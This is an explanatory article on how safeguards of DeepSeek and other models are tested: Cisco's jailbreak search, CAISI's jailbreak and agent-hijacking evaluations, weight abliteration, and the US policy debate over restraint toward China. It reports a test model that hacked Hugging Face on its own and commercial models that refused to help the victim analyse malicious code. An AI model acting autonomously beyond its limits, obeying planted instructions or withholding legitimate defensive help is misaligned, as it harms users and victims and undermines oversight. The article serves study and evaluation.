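# Safety tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models as evidence in the debate over American restraint

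## How a model's safeguards are tested, and why the results matter to the race with China

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with dangerous tasks as well as useful ones, and the companies that make them try to block the dangerous ones. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, companies, government institutes and nonprofits have tested how reliably Chinese models refuse dangerous requests. Most reported that they do so less reliably than the leading American models. These findings are now used as evidence in the debate over whether American developers can risk slowing down for safety's sake if Chinese developers may not.

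### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A model gives a *refusal* when it declines to answer or act on a request. For example, a developer might train a chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a reader then asks who the murderer is, the chatbot will probably, but not certainly, reply that it won't spoil the book. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) describes how large numbers of workers teach models when to refuse, and how the models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones.

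A *jailbreak* is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. If a model won't tell a reader who the murderer in a mystery is, for example, the reader might get the name by asking for a poem in which the murderer confesses. WXXI News mentions poems as one disguise that has worked on real chatbots. *Safeguards* are whatever a developer builds in to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, whether plain or disguised.

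Testers measure a model's safeguards by sending it a fixed set of requests and calculating the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get the result the attacker wanted. If the reader tries the poem trick on fifty novels and learns twenty endings, the rate is 40%.

Testers still have to decide what counts as a success, and they can be strict or lenient. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models. It failed any model that gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or that scored below 90 out of 100 overall, so a model could fail even if it refused nearly every request. Three in five models failed by that standard, CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

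An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so that it can read a mailbox, open files or run programs for its user. *Agent hijacking* means planting instructions in an email, document or web page so that an agent reading it acts against its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, explained in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that agents are vulnerable because they generally receive their trusted instructions and the material they are working on as a single input, with no clear separation between them. In CAISI's tests, the agent is given a legitimate task and, while doing it, reads planted text meant to make it carry out a second one. The mildest of these second tasks was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. If a user asks for a summary of the week's messages, and the agent also sends that email because of an instruction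 planted in one of them, the hijacking has worked.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a hijacking, where the attacker is whoever wrote the planted text.

The same experiments show that an attack success rate depends on the attacks tried as well as on the model. CAISI ran them on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in October 2024 and which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with British government testers to devise attacks specifically for the same, unchanged model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time.

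Repeated tries also help the attacker. On five selected tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have succeeded practically always, so some of the attacks must have failed every time while others worked more often than the average suggests. The average also covered harms of very different severity, from the innocuous email to copying and deleting a user's files for ransom. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack the testers used and how many times they tried it.

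CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, which were among the most capable at the time. The contestants found at least one successful attack on every model, but they found far more on some than on others, so it still makes sense to compare models. The more capable models weren't uniformly more resistant.

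### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Reports on AI safety often conflate three questions that have different answers. A model's *capability* is what it can do. Its *safeguards* affect whether it will do those things for a malicious user. Its *behaviour as an agent* concerns whether it acts against its instructions when nobody has prompted it to. Hijacking belongs with safeguards, because an attacker supplies the prompt.

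In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive called the hack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). The break-in took considerable capability, and it was also a failure of behaviour. Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers, first tried to investigate with the help of commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, as Hall (2026) reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The company then turned to a Chinese model.

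It's hard to say which country's models were safer in that incident. The American models had stricter refusals, which obstructed the victim of an attack, but an American model had carried out the attack. Knowing how often a model refuses is not enough to predict how it will behave when it works unsupervised.

A refusal test also doesn't establish how much harm an answer could do. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism said that its scores show whether a model supplies the answer, not whether anyone could carry out an attack with it. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI systems, gave roughly 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. They also answered most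 of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Such a model has weak safeguards in this area, but a would-be poisoner who relied on it would often get wrong chemistry. Measuring *uplift*, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, therefore takes more than counting refusals.

### Open weights and the two places where safeguards sit

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most powerful models private, and users reach those models through the companies' services. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said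 some companies control your dealings with the helper and others let you take the helper home.

Chinese developers have mostly released open-weight models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cited. The American companies OpenAI, Meta and Google have also released open-weight models.

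Openness matters to the tests because only some safeguards come with a model's weights. *Model-level safeguards* are refusals trained into the model itself, and they remain in the weights until someone removes them. *System-level safeguards* are the filters and monitoring that a developer runs around a model it hosts, and they are absent when others host it. According to Baptista and Chen, the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model had both kinds. The company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of such a model gets the training but can leave out the screening.

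A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse and act on it. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. If someone runs a copy of a model on their own computer, the developer has no account to ban and may never learn how the copy is being used.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals themselves. The usual technique, known as abliteration, alters the weights so that the model can no longer refuse requests. It once took expertise, but free tools have made it much easier. In May 2026 WXXI News counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. On Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, unmodified open-weight models generally scored about as well as closed ones, but abliteration cut the score of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B from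 97 out of 100 to around 3.

Jailbreak tests can establish only so much about an open-weight model, because people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. CAISI acknowledged this in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and noted that it had measured resistance to jailbreak prompts. A good score means that the model resists jailbreaking by people who use it unmodified, who are probably most users, but its safeguards are little obstacle to a determined attacker with his own copy. Hijacking tests mostly avoid this problem, because the person running the agent is the one who would be harmed and has every reason to leave its defences in place.

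Testers also switch some safeguards off on purpose. When CAISI assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it compared the model's skill at cyberattacks with that of closed American models. CAISI disabled the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what those models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so the scores measure capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get an American model to do.

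### The government testers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing tests and guidelines to advance the science of AI safety and address the technology's risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name and emphasis, complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security".

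The new centre, CAISI, kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* added work on foreign rivals, including assessments of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and of vulnerabilities or hidden malicious behaviour in the adversaries' systems. It also gave CAISI the job of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The body that measures Chinese models thus has a duty to advance American ones. This is a reason to look closely at how it chose its comparisons, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

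A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan recommends that CAISI study frontier models from China for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish evaluations as appropriate. It also recommends that CAISI assess security vulnerabilities and foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI in the American economy, and compare the capabilities of American and adversary AI. Both are recommended policy actions, though NIST later wrote that the plan "directs" CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Neither item mentions refusals of harmful requests, but CAISI also tested refusals in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious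 requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

The centre was renamed again after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with largely the same tasks, according to NIST's page. It published its evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 as CAISI.

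Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It helped devise the hijacking attacks on Claude, and in 2026 it published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability.

### The competition argument

In the American debate, *restraint* means slowing development, delaying a release or keeping costly safety measures when rivals may not do the same. The competition argument is that restraint by American developers alone would give China the advantage.

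The Trump administration's official page for *America's AI Action Plan* begins with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours quoted him in *China's AI runs on American chips*. It doubted his conclusion but described the worry behind it, which is that if the United States slowed down and China didn't, an authoritarian government might build the most powerful technology in history.

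The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the American lead is short enough for a months-long delay to use up much of it. 80,000 Hours itself put the lead at about six and a half months, based on scores on dozens of tests. The other two are that Chinese developers would keep going if the Americans stopped, and that being first matters a great deal.

An attack success rate is evidence only about a model's safeguards. Anyone who uses it to argue for or against American restraint must also explain what weak safeguards in Chinese models imply for American developers. People have reached opposite conclusions about this, so both sides of the debate cite the same test results.

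## DeepSeek R1 in early 2025: Cisco's jailbreak test and Anthropic's bioweapons claim

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two American companies soon reported that its safeguards were poor. On 31 January Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a jailbreak test it had run with the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 failed to block any of the harmful requests. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that DeepSeek had done worse than practically any other model in his company's bioweapons tests.

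Cisco's 100% figure covers many kinds of harm, from misinformation to cybercrime, and Amodei gave no percentage for Anthropic's bioweapons test. News reports often mentioned the two together, so a reader could easily conclude that R1 had answered 100% of Anthropic's bioweapons questions.

### Cisco's fifty requests

Cisco's team came from Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. For each request, they ran an algorithm that searches for a wording the model will comply with, and they counted a success whenever the algorithm found one. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0, so the same prompt should get much the same answer every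 time. The test cost less than $50 in total.

The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1, but that doesn't mean R1 would have answered all 50 if asked directly. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the algorithm disguised them, although Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described them as 50 common jailbreak prompts.

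R1 was much less compliant when nobody disguised the request. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also used HarmBench, with a second model judging whether each answer was harmful. R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of the original requests and 72.5% of those it had reworded as jailbreaks. DeepSeek later reported a similar pattern from its own tests in a version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 gave unsafe answers to about 25% of the test questions in their original form and about 86% under jailbreaks, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose only from 22% to 30%. So R1 did have some model-level safeguards, but jailbreaks got past them much more often than they got past GPT-4o's.

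DeepSeek also reported that R1 rejected about 80% of requests when the company's "risk control system", a filter outside the model, was on. People who run the downloaded weights don't get that filter. Cisco didn't specify whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service or another host, and by DeepSeek's account the difference could greatly change the result.

Cisco ran the same test on five American models and published the results as a chart. The table gives the rates reported in ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, except the rate for Claude, on which press reports disagreed.

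| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | open | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 13 | 26% |

ITPro gave Claude's failure rate as 26%, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. SecurityWeek reported that every model other than R1 and o1 had scored between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also supports the higher figure. It shows Claude failing on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and on an average of about 26% in the other categories. If eight of the 50 requests concerned cybercrime, Claude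 failed on seven of those and about 11 of the other 42, for a total of 18, or 36%. ITPro seems to have used the average for the other categories as the overall rate.

### How much fifty requests can establish

Fifty is a small sample, so some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such scores, gives the probability of a gap at least as wide as the one observed if the two models were equally easy to jailbreak.

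R1 and Llama together blocked two of 100 requests, and Llama blocked both. If those two blocks had fallen at random, they would have landed on the same model about half the time (49/99, p ≈ 0.5), so the result is no evidence of a difference between the two models. GPT-4o blocked seven requests and R1 blocked none. The probability of all seven landing on one model by chance is about 1 in 80 (p ≈ 0.01), so R1 probably was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o. The equivalent probability is about one in a million for Gemini, the next model down the table, and smaller still for Claude and o1-preview.

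If Cisco gave every model the same 50 requests, a test that compares the models request by request would suit the data better. It leads to the same conclusions, with p-values of 0.5 for Llama and about 0.016 for GPT-4o.

R1 failed all 50 prompts in the test, but its true failure rate over all of HarmBench could easily have been a few points below 100%. A model that yields to 94% of such requests would still fail 50 in a row about one time in twenty.

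These calculations account only for chance in which requests Cisco drew. They can't show whether a different attack would have ranked the models differently. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) later tested closed frontier models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and found that the ranking changed. They warned that the success rate of single-prompt attacks may be an insufficient basis for safety decisions.

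It's hard to draw a conclusion about China from the 2025 figures. R1 was the only Chinese model in the comparison, and the test couldn't distinguish it from Meta's model. OpenAI had both the most resistant model and one that failed 43 times out of 50, a larger gap than the one between R1 and the weaker American models. Commenters on Cisco's post made roughly this point. Someone who read only the Fortune article would have missed it, because Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview. Cisco had encouraged readers to see R1 as an outlier by writing that its result "contrasts starkly with other leading models".

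### Did cheap training weaken R1?

To explain the results, Cisco suggested that the methods DeepSeek used to train R1 cheaply, reportedly for about $6 million, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". These methods included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

ITPro fairly objected that nothing in the test directly linked R1's training to its score. Llama did about as badly, though it came from a far richer company. The most resistant model in the table, o1-preview, is a reasoning model like R1, so training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily ruin its safeguards.

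Later evidence gives part of Cisco's suggestion some support. DeepSeek built R1 by further training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the extra training did. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 was significantly less safe than V3 in some categories, including chemical and biological weapons. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that jailbreaks got unsafe answers from V3 about 36% of the time, compared with 86% for R1. Something in the extra training probably weakened the model's refusals. This doesn't show that low cost was a factor, since DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into refusals at that stage.

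### Chemical and biological requests

Cisco also broke its results down by type of harm, and R1 failed on every request in every category. An online commenter who had looked at the breakdown wrote that R1, Llama and GPT-4o did equally badly on chemical and biological requests. If that's correct, two of the American models in the test also failed on every request in the category that worries people most.

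Cisco's jailbreak test does not support strong conclusions in either direction, because its fifty requests were spread over six or seven categories, with only seven or eight in each.

 

A model that complies with only two thirds of such requests would still fail seven in a row about one time in seventeen.

Other researchers got conflicting results on chemical and biological requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial number of these requests, while Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered 3.6% of them. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) instead reports that the GPT models were more vulnerable on these requests and that every DeepSeek variant resisted the jailbreaks. On ordinary harmful requests, however, jailbreaks succeeded about 48% of the time against a DeepSeek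 model and 25% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. The study doesn't refute Cisco's, because that DeepSeek model had 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full R1, and the GPT-4 versions were older than GPT-4o. But its results show that it is risky to infer how a model handles biology from its overall score.

### Amodei's claim

Amodei made his claim on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, after its host, Jordan Schneider, asked if he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

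The test he described mostly measures capability, because it checks whether a model can produce information that is hard to look up, but his complaint was about safeguards. He then said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

His advice to DeepSeek was friendlier than the headlines suggested. He called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take seriously both the misuse of AI and the chance of AI systems acting on their own. He hoped they would come to work in the United States or, failing that, at least worry about the risks. He also said he'd be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The interview was mainly about export controls, which he defended as a way to gain a lead that could allow more time for safety work.

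Amodei didn't name the model version, describe the prompts or give any figures. To check his claim, an outsider would need to know which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested and whether DeepSeek's own filter was running. They would also need the questions, the number of tries, the rule for what counted as a refusal, and the scores of other models, including Claude, on the same questions. To judge how dangerous the answers were, they would need experts to check them for accuracy.

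Anthropic had a decent reason not to publish the questions, because a list of the most useful things to ask about bioweapons is itself dangerous. But it could have published the number of questions and the rates without that risk, or given the questions to a government tester.

### The figures Anthropic gave later

In June 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said that systems from companies like DeepSeek carried the same risks of misuse as American ones but lacked the measures that Anthropic and others used to reduce them (Clark, 2025). The main intervention Anthropic could find, he said, was one that made the models conform to party doctrine. In a written follow-up question, Representative Haley Stevens assumed that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" the malicious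 requests that R1 answered.

Clark's (2025) reply in *Questions for the Record* doesn't support that. Anthropic had tested R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025, with 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which specialists rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

If the models were equally willing to answer, the probability of gaps this large would be about 0.01 and 0.03 by Fisher's test, so DeepSeek's model was very likely more compliant. Even so, the Claude models failed to refuse about half the questions, which makes the contrast between the companies narrower than Amodei's interview suggested. Clark didn't publish the questions, so Claude may have answered the milder ones and refused the worst. He also didn't mention whether Anthropic's system-level filters were running at the time.

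Amodei was talking about an earlier version in February, so the four refusals don't show that he was wrong. But Anthropic's written statements about the original R1 were more moderate than "absolutely no blocks". In March the company wrote that R1 had answered most of its bioweapons questions, and in September Clark wrote that it "rarely refused". Clark also confirmed Amodei's caveat, writing that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks and that the May update had made limited progress in biology.

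### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the White House for

In March 2025, both companies responded to a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan and cited DeepSeek's compliance with harmful requests in their arguments.

Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent", but that the model had no direct national security capabilities. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI that June), give testers secure computers and have NIST develop national security tests. It also wrote that developers like itself should have to test for critical risks if evidence emerged that AI systems posed them.

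The submission also called for tighter export controls, including a ban on selling China the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The argument for these controls was about keeping the American lead and had little to do with R1's refusals.

In a less quoted passage of the same document, Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of bioweapons development. So in the spring of 2025, Anthropic was worried about the biological knowledge of an American model, even though the model with weak refusals was Chinese.

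OpenAI's submission came a week later from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's" for crimes such as identity fraud and the theft of intellectual property, and attributed this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property. The submission links to Cisco's report, but that report mentions neither crime. R1 failed on 100% of Cisco's test requests, but OpenAI's own GPT-4o failed on 86% and Meta's Llama on 96%, so the party's attitude cannot be the only cause of such high failure rates.

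Lehane's proposals were quite different from Anthropic's. He asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield American developers from state laws on the safety of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. He applied the competition argument to such laws, arguing that they would help China catch up because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He also proposed that data centres in countries friendly to the United States might have to exclude Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

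The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, called these proposals anticompetitive. He also objected to Lehane's warning that Beijing could order DeepSeek to alter its models to harm their users, because he thought Lehane misunderstood DeepSeek's open release of its models. Someone who already has a copy of the weights can keep using it whatever DeepSeek does later.

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar complaints about R1, but Anthropic asked for more testing while OpenAI asked for relief from state safety rules. Neither proposed that American developers slow down. The refusal results can't show which company was right, but they give some support to Anthropic's request for government testing, because a private claim about bioweapons is hard to trust until someone independent has checked it. They give little support to OpenAI's request, since R1 could be very easy to jailbreak whether or not California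 law burdens American firms.

When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic was fairly pleased. It noted in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

### Interested parties

The companies that publicised these results all had a commercial interest in them. Cisco sells a product, AI Defense, that tests models with a similar method, and its report recommended that businesses buy third-party guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek for customers. Export controls would slow DeepSeek down, a ban on its models would remove it from some markets, and relief from state laws would save OpenAI money.

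An interested party can still be right, so it makes sense to look for independent evidence. There is plenty for Cisco's main finding. Other researchers also found high jailbreak success rates for R1, and so did DeepSeek, which had every reason to hope for a better result. Cisco's chart also showed poor results for Meta and OpenAI models, which a company bent on making China look bad might have left out.

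Anthropic's claim is less well supported. Nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the test. The *Thoughtology* result is consistent with the claim, but it comes from a public set of requests that covers drugs and chemical weapons as well as biological weapons. The best evidence of Anthropic's good faith is that it made several admissions against its own interest. It said that R1 was not yet dangerous and that Claude 3.7 was worrying, and it told Congress that Claude 4 models had refused only about half of the questions.

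### A "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

R1 may not have been capable enough to be dangerous, but Steven Adler, who used to lead the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argued that refusals would matter once models were, and that such models were arriving. He made the argument in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025), published in the online magazine Lawfare in May 2025.

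Adler cited Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released the week before. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with only a basic scientific background make and use biological weapons, so it had added protections against jailbreaks and theft of the model. Adler expected other developers to build equally capable models before long. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months before DeepSeek roughly matched it, and he thought developers had few secrets left that could maintain such a lead. Some of those other developers would take fewer precautions than Anthropic because no American law required any.

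He used a company like DeepSeek as his example of the worst case. Anyone could download its model, nobody could enforce limits on the copies, and the company was outside American jurisdiction. He acknowledged that Anthropic had an incentive to describe DeepSeek as it did, and asked readers to consider what would follow if the description was correct.

Adler also considered reasons the danger might be overstated. Few people want to kill others with a disease, the materials may be harder to get than the knowledge, and Anthropic might have misjudged its own model. He didn't find it comforting to rely on any of these, but he didn't estimate how likely they were. Much of the argument depends on that estimate, because a model that answers every question adds little to the danger if a lack of laboratory skill and materials stops most would-be attackers.

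Treating refusals as the remedy is also a problem, because a determined attacker can get a copy of an open-weight model that lacks them. If such a model has dangerous knowledge of biology, the most important decision is whether to release the weights at all. American government testers examined biology refusals again in 2026, with GLM-5.2.

Adler argued against a race with China, because an American company that built a dangerous system first would not stop a Chinese company from building one shortly afterwards. He wanted laws requiring developers to test their most advanced models, perhaps with a minimum testing period so that nobody gained by rushing. Internationally, he called for "mutual containment" and pointed out that governments had negotiated bans on chemical weapons.

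## CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, part of the American government, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first time a government agency had comprehensively assessed DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak and hijack than the American ones. It also found them less capable, more expensive for the same results and more prone to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's version of events.

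Unlike Cisco and Anthropic, CAISI had no product to sell, but part of its job was to advance American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI was winning, a claim less well supported than the measurements themselves.

### How CAISI set up the comparison

The three DeepSeek models were the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, the newest and most capable. CAISI compared them with four American models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three from OpenAI, which were GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss.

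CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Thirteen measured performance in areas such as science, mathematics and software engineering. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST.

TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of sending requests to the developers' services. This must refer to DeepSeek's models and perhaps gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. CAISI therefore tested only the safeguards built into DeepSeek's models, not the filter on the company's own service. It isn't obviously fair to compare a model without that filter to a hosted American product.

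A tester who runs someone else's model may also get a setting wrong and make the model look worse than it is. CAISI's scores offer some reassurance about this. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, the scores were closer to the developers' own figures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on SWE-bench, where models try to fix real software problems. On SWE-bench, the American models also scored below their developers' figures. OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5, while CAISI measured 63%, and the gaps for gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models were even larger. CAISI suggested several possible causes, including differences in the tools the models had and in how much text they could use. It would probably have left this comparison out if it had only wanted to make American companies look good.

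By 2026 CAISI was explicitly checking for setup errors. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it first made sure it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on the hardest part of GPQA.

DeepSeek's models lagged furthest behind the American ones in software engineering and hacking, and were much closer in science and mathematics. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, TechRepublic reported. The hacking gap matters for the safeguard results because the models that were more compliant in the autumn of 2025 were also weaker at hacking, and a model that readily helps with a cyberattack does less harm if its help is poor.

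### The jailbreak test

CAISI began with requests that NIST called "overtly malicious". Cybernews listed hacking, scams and violence among the subjects. Overt malice makes the results easier to interpret. Refusing to explain how a toxin works could be a mistake, because the question might come from a student, but there is little doubt that a model should refuse to help someone rob pensioners with fake bank emails.

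When CAISI then applied a common jailbreaking technique to the requests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1, the newest, complied with nearly all of the requests, according to Cybernews.

In its announcement, NIST didn't name the technique or explain how CAISI graded the answers, and both affect the result. A model could have "responded" with usable instructions or with a vague paragraph. TechRepublic described DeepSeek's answers as detailed, so at least some were probably more than vague paragraphs. It also gave slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% is just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so TechRepublic may have been describing the other DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request.

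A lenient grader would have raised every model's score, and it's hard to see how leniency alone could produce a gap of 86 percentage points. Chance is even less plausible. If CAISI had used only 50 requests, as Cisco did, these rates would mean that R1-0528 answered 47 and an American model answered four. Two equally resistant models would almost never differ by that much.

CAISI's result is in one way worse for DeepSeek than Cisco's, because a technique already in circulation was enough. CAISI didn't have to search for wording that worked on each request, and someone could copy the technique from a website and use it without any skill.

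For the same reason, a determined attacker would probably succeed against the American models more than 8% of the time. Developers can train their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, but attacks devised for a particular model can succeed far more often, as CAISI's earlier hijacking tests on Claude had shown.

### The twelvefold hijacking figure

CAISI already had a method for testing whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent. Its earlier experiments on Claude had used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo places the agent in a simulated office, travel agency, bank or Slack workspace and gives it tools. CAISI had added more dangerous tasks for the attacker, such as sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money.

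The DeepSeek evaluation covered the same sort of harm. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials.

NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Its announcement included no success rates for either group. News reports included some rates, but for R1 and V3.1 rather than R1-0528.

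| Test | DeepSeek model | American comparison | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | reference models: 8% | 86 | about 12 | NIST |
| Sends phishing emails when hijacked | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% | 48 | none | Cybernews |
| Tries to pass on two-factor login codes when hijacked | R1: 37% | U.S. models: 4% | 33 | about 9 | TechRepublic |

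A ratio of 12 is compatible with very different levels of danger. If American agents obeyed 1% of the planted instructions and DeepSeek's obeyed 12%, most attacks would fail against both. If the rates were 8% and 96%, nearly all attacks on DeepSeek's agents would succeed. The American rate can't have been much above 8%, because DeepSeek's would then exceed 100%, but the ratio is consistent with any lower rate.

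Ratios also become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. On phishing, no ratio between V3.1 and GPT-5 can be calculated because GPT-5's rate was zero. If GPT-5 had fallen for one attack in a hundred, V3.1 would have been 48 times more likely to obey, and if it had fallen for four, 12 times. A few successful attacks on the American model would greatly change the headline figure, even though V3.1 would be as vulnerable as before.

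The result described as "nine times more likely to obey" looks smaller when the failed attacks are counted instead. On the login codes, R1 resisted 63% of the time and the American models 96%, so the American models were only about one and a half times as likely to resist.

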